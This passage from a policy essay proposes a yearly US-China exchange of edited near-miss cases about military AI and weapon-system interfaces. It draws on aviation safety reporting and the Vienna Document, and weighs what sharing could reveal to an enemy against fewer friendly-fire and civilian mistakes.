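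NASA has received well over a million reports. They can reveal early on that pilots keep confusing two settings, well before this causes a death. But people choose what to report, so the reports do not show how often each mistake occurs.

A military could copy most of this. A Patriot operator who nearly fired because the "ready" command did something unexpected could report it to an office outside the chain of command. Soldiers have reason to keep quiet, since an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director after the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown. An operator who expects a reprimand may fix the immediate problem without reporting it, and the next crew will then get no warning about the same command.

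Such a system would have to come before any international exchange, because a country cannot share near misses that its own crews hide from it. Each report would need two edits, one to protect the operator who made it and a second to remove military secrets before the case went abroad.

### What a yearly exchange could cover

An exchange could combine the naval schedule with edited cases like those in aviation. Before each meeting, each country would write up three cases of a page each. Operators and interface engineers would then question one another about them for two days. The cases could cover the following topics:

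| Topic | What each side could describe | What it would keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | How a display should show that a sensor or data link has failed | Which of its sensors fail, and how often |
| Confusing controls | A command that operators misunderstood, redrawn on a generic screen | The real screen and firing procedure |
| Old data | How users can see the age and source of target information | The targets and the sources |
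| Testing | How testers plant errors and count what crews miss | The planted errors and the catch rates |
| Training | Accidents already in the public record, or disguised ones, and the lessons from them | Current tactics |

A case based on USS Gettysburg and the Patriot that shot down the Tornado might read:

> A crew queried an aircraft and received no friendly reply. The display did not show that the crew's own equipment might be unable to receive one, and the crew treated the lack of a reply as evidence of an enemy. The display should use different symbols for "no reply" and "unable to tell".

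This contains no code, radar range or error rate, but a designer in another country could act on it the same day.

A year later, each side could report whether the case had led it to check its own equipment, without revealing what the check found. If the answer was always no, both would know that the meetings were achieving little.

The first meetings could discuss accidents that are already public. The United States has many, including the Vincennes and Patriot shootdowns. China's military publishes much less about its own accidents, so American officials might feel they were giving more than they received. But American crews would benefit if a Chinese air-defence crew became less likely to mistake one of their aircraft for a missile.

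### Whether sharing would help an enemy

An enemy could exploit a weakness it learned about in such an exchange. If a navy admitted that its displays did not show when identification equipment had failed, an enemy might try to make that equipment fail. The US Navy's fault affected ships across the fleet, and repairing such a fault can take years. Countries should therefore hold back a case until they have fixed the equipment, even though this delays the warning to others.

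Anonymity would help less than it does in aviation. With only two countries in the exchange, each knows that any case it did not submit came from the other. If ten countries sent their cases to a neutral organisation, any case a country did not submit could have come from any of the other nine. This is a good reason to include more countries, although rivals may speak less freely in a larger group.

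The exchange might also teach an enemy how to overload operators. If an attacker knew that the two operators at the army base described earlier could check only ten drones in time, it would send more. But most attackers will send as many drones as they can afford anyway, and research on the psychology of overload, including the results of the Tomahawk experiments, is already public.

Exact settings are more dangerous to reveal. Suppose the base's display switches from individual checks to a single group approval when there are more than 12 drones. An enemy who knew the number could send 13 to make sure nobody checked them individually. Countries could safely share the method they use to find such a limit, but not the limit itself.

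A better display may also help a rival fight. An altitude line that helps a crew recognise an airliner could also help it recognise a bomber. The exchange should therefore concentrate on failures that lead crews to attack friendly aircraft or civilians, and leave out ways to find and strike targets faster. Rivals would still gain some military benefit, which governments would have to weigh against the danger of being shot at by mistake.

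### Verification and trust

Kahl writes that agreements on military AI are difficult to verify because the same software can run on civilian and military networks, and an outside observer can rarely tell whether a drone or satellite uses AI. Checking closely enough to find out could expose each side's secrets. An agreement that required people to approve every strike would be very hard to verify, because the approvals could be as brief as those Israeli officers described.

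Design lessons need much less verification. If a Chinese engineer claims that crews confuse two symbols, the Americans can test those symbols on their own crews, and the results won't depend on whether the engineer's story is true. A country that adopted a rival's design without testing it could be misled, so both sides should treat what they hear as ideas to test.

The exchange would be less reliable as evidence of intentions, because a country could submit trivial cases every year and hide serious ones. The other side would then have wasted a few days of its engineers' time, but would not have given up any weapon or relied on a false promise.

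China's record gives good reason to doubt that it would use a new channel in a crisis. War on the Rocks reports that Beijing rarely uses the crisis links it has agreed to, whereas Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times during the Cold War. China did not answer calls from Washington after American aircraft bombed its embassy in Belgrade in 1999 or after American and Chinese military aircraft collided in 2001, according to *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*.

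This record is a stronger objection to Qi's channel than to a yearly meeting. An exchange of written cases can work without anyone answering a telephone within minutes, and a meeting that slips by six months is still useful.

Edelman says the Brookings talks rest on "mutual interest" rather than trust. The aviation scheme also suggests that good rules can partly replace trust, since pilots who would not confess to the FAA were willing to write to NASA. Countries have no similarly neutral body for military secrets. The UN's disarmament research institute could perhaps keep a collection of edited cases, but governments would probably have to remove anything sensitive themselves before submitting them.

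### Starting with less intrusive measures

Nicolò Miotto takes the Vienna Document, an agreement on military transparency in Europe and its neighbourhood, as a model for confidence-building on military AI, and argues for starting with less intrusive measures. The document's history supports this approach. In 1975, European countries, the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union made a political commitment to give notice of large military manoeuvres, without inspections. A 1986 agreement tightened the notification rules and allowed inspections on the ground. The first Vienna Document followed in 1990 and added a yearly exchange of information about forces.

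The Soviet Union would almost certainly have rejected inspections in 1975. Eleven years of smaller steps gave officials experience with notifications, although Mikhail Gorbachev's rise to power probably did more to make inspections acceptable.

For interfaces, a similar sequence might be:

1. Each country publishes its principles for interface design and training.
2. Experts meet every year to discuss public accidents, and later edited cases.
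3. Militaries give each other readouts after exercises that involve AI.
4. Officers visit a training simulator that contains no secret software.

Sun's caution about rushing into military talks supports the same conclusion, as does the advice of Xiao Qian, another Tsinghua participant, to start with principles and best practices in areas of low sensitivity. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) argues that practical cooperation should exist alongside competition.

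The easiest measures may achieve very little. Published principles tend to be as general as the Geneva texts, and a country could endorse clear displays without changing any of its own. The second step would probably help crews soonest, because it deals with particular mistakes. Experts could start on it almost immediately, using accidents that are already public and need no declassification.

The Vienna Document also shows the limits of transparency measures. In February 2022 Ukraine used its procedures to ask Russia to explain the troops gathering near the border. Russia gave no explanation and invaded later that month. Such measures can correct a mistaken belief that an attack is coming, but they cannot stop a government that has decided to attack. An exchange on interfaces would have the same limit, so countries should judge it by whether their crews make fewer mistakes.
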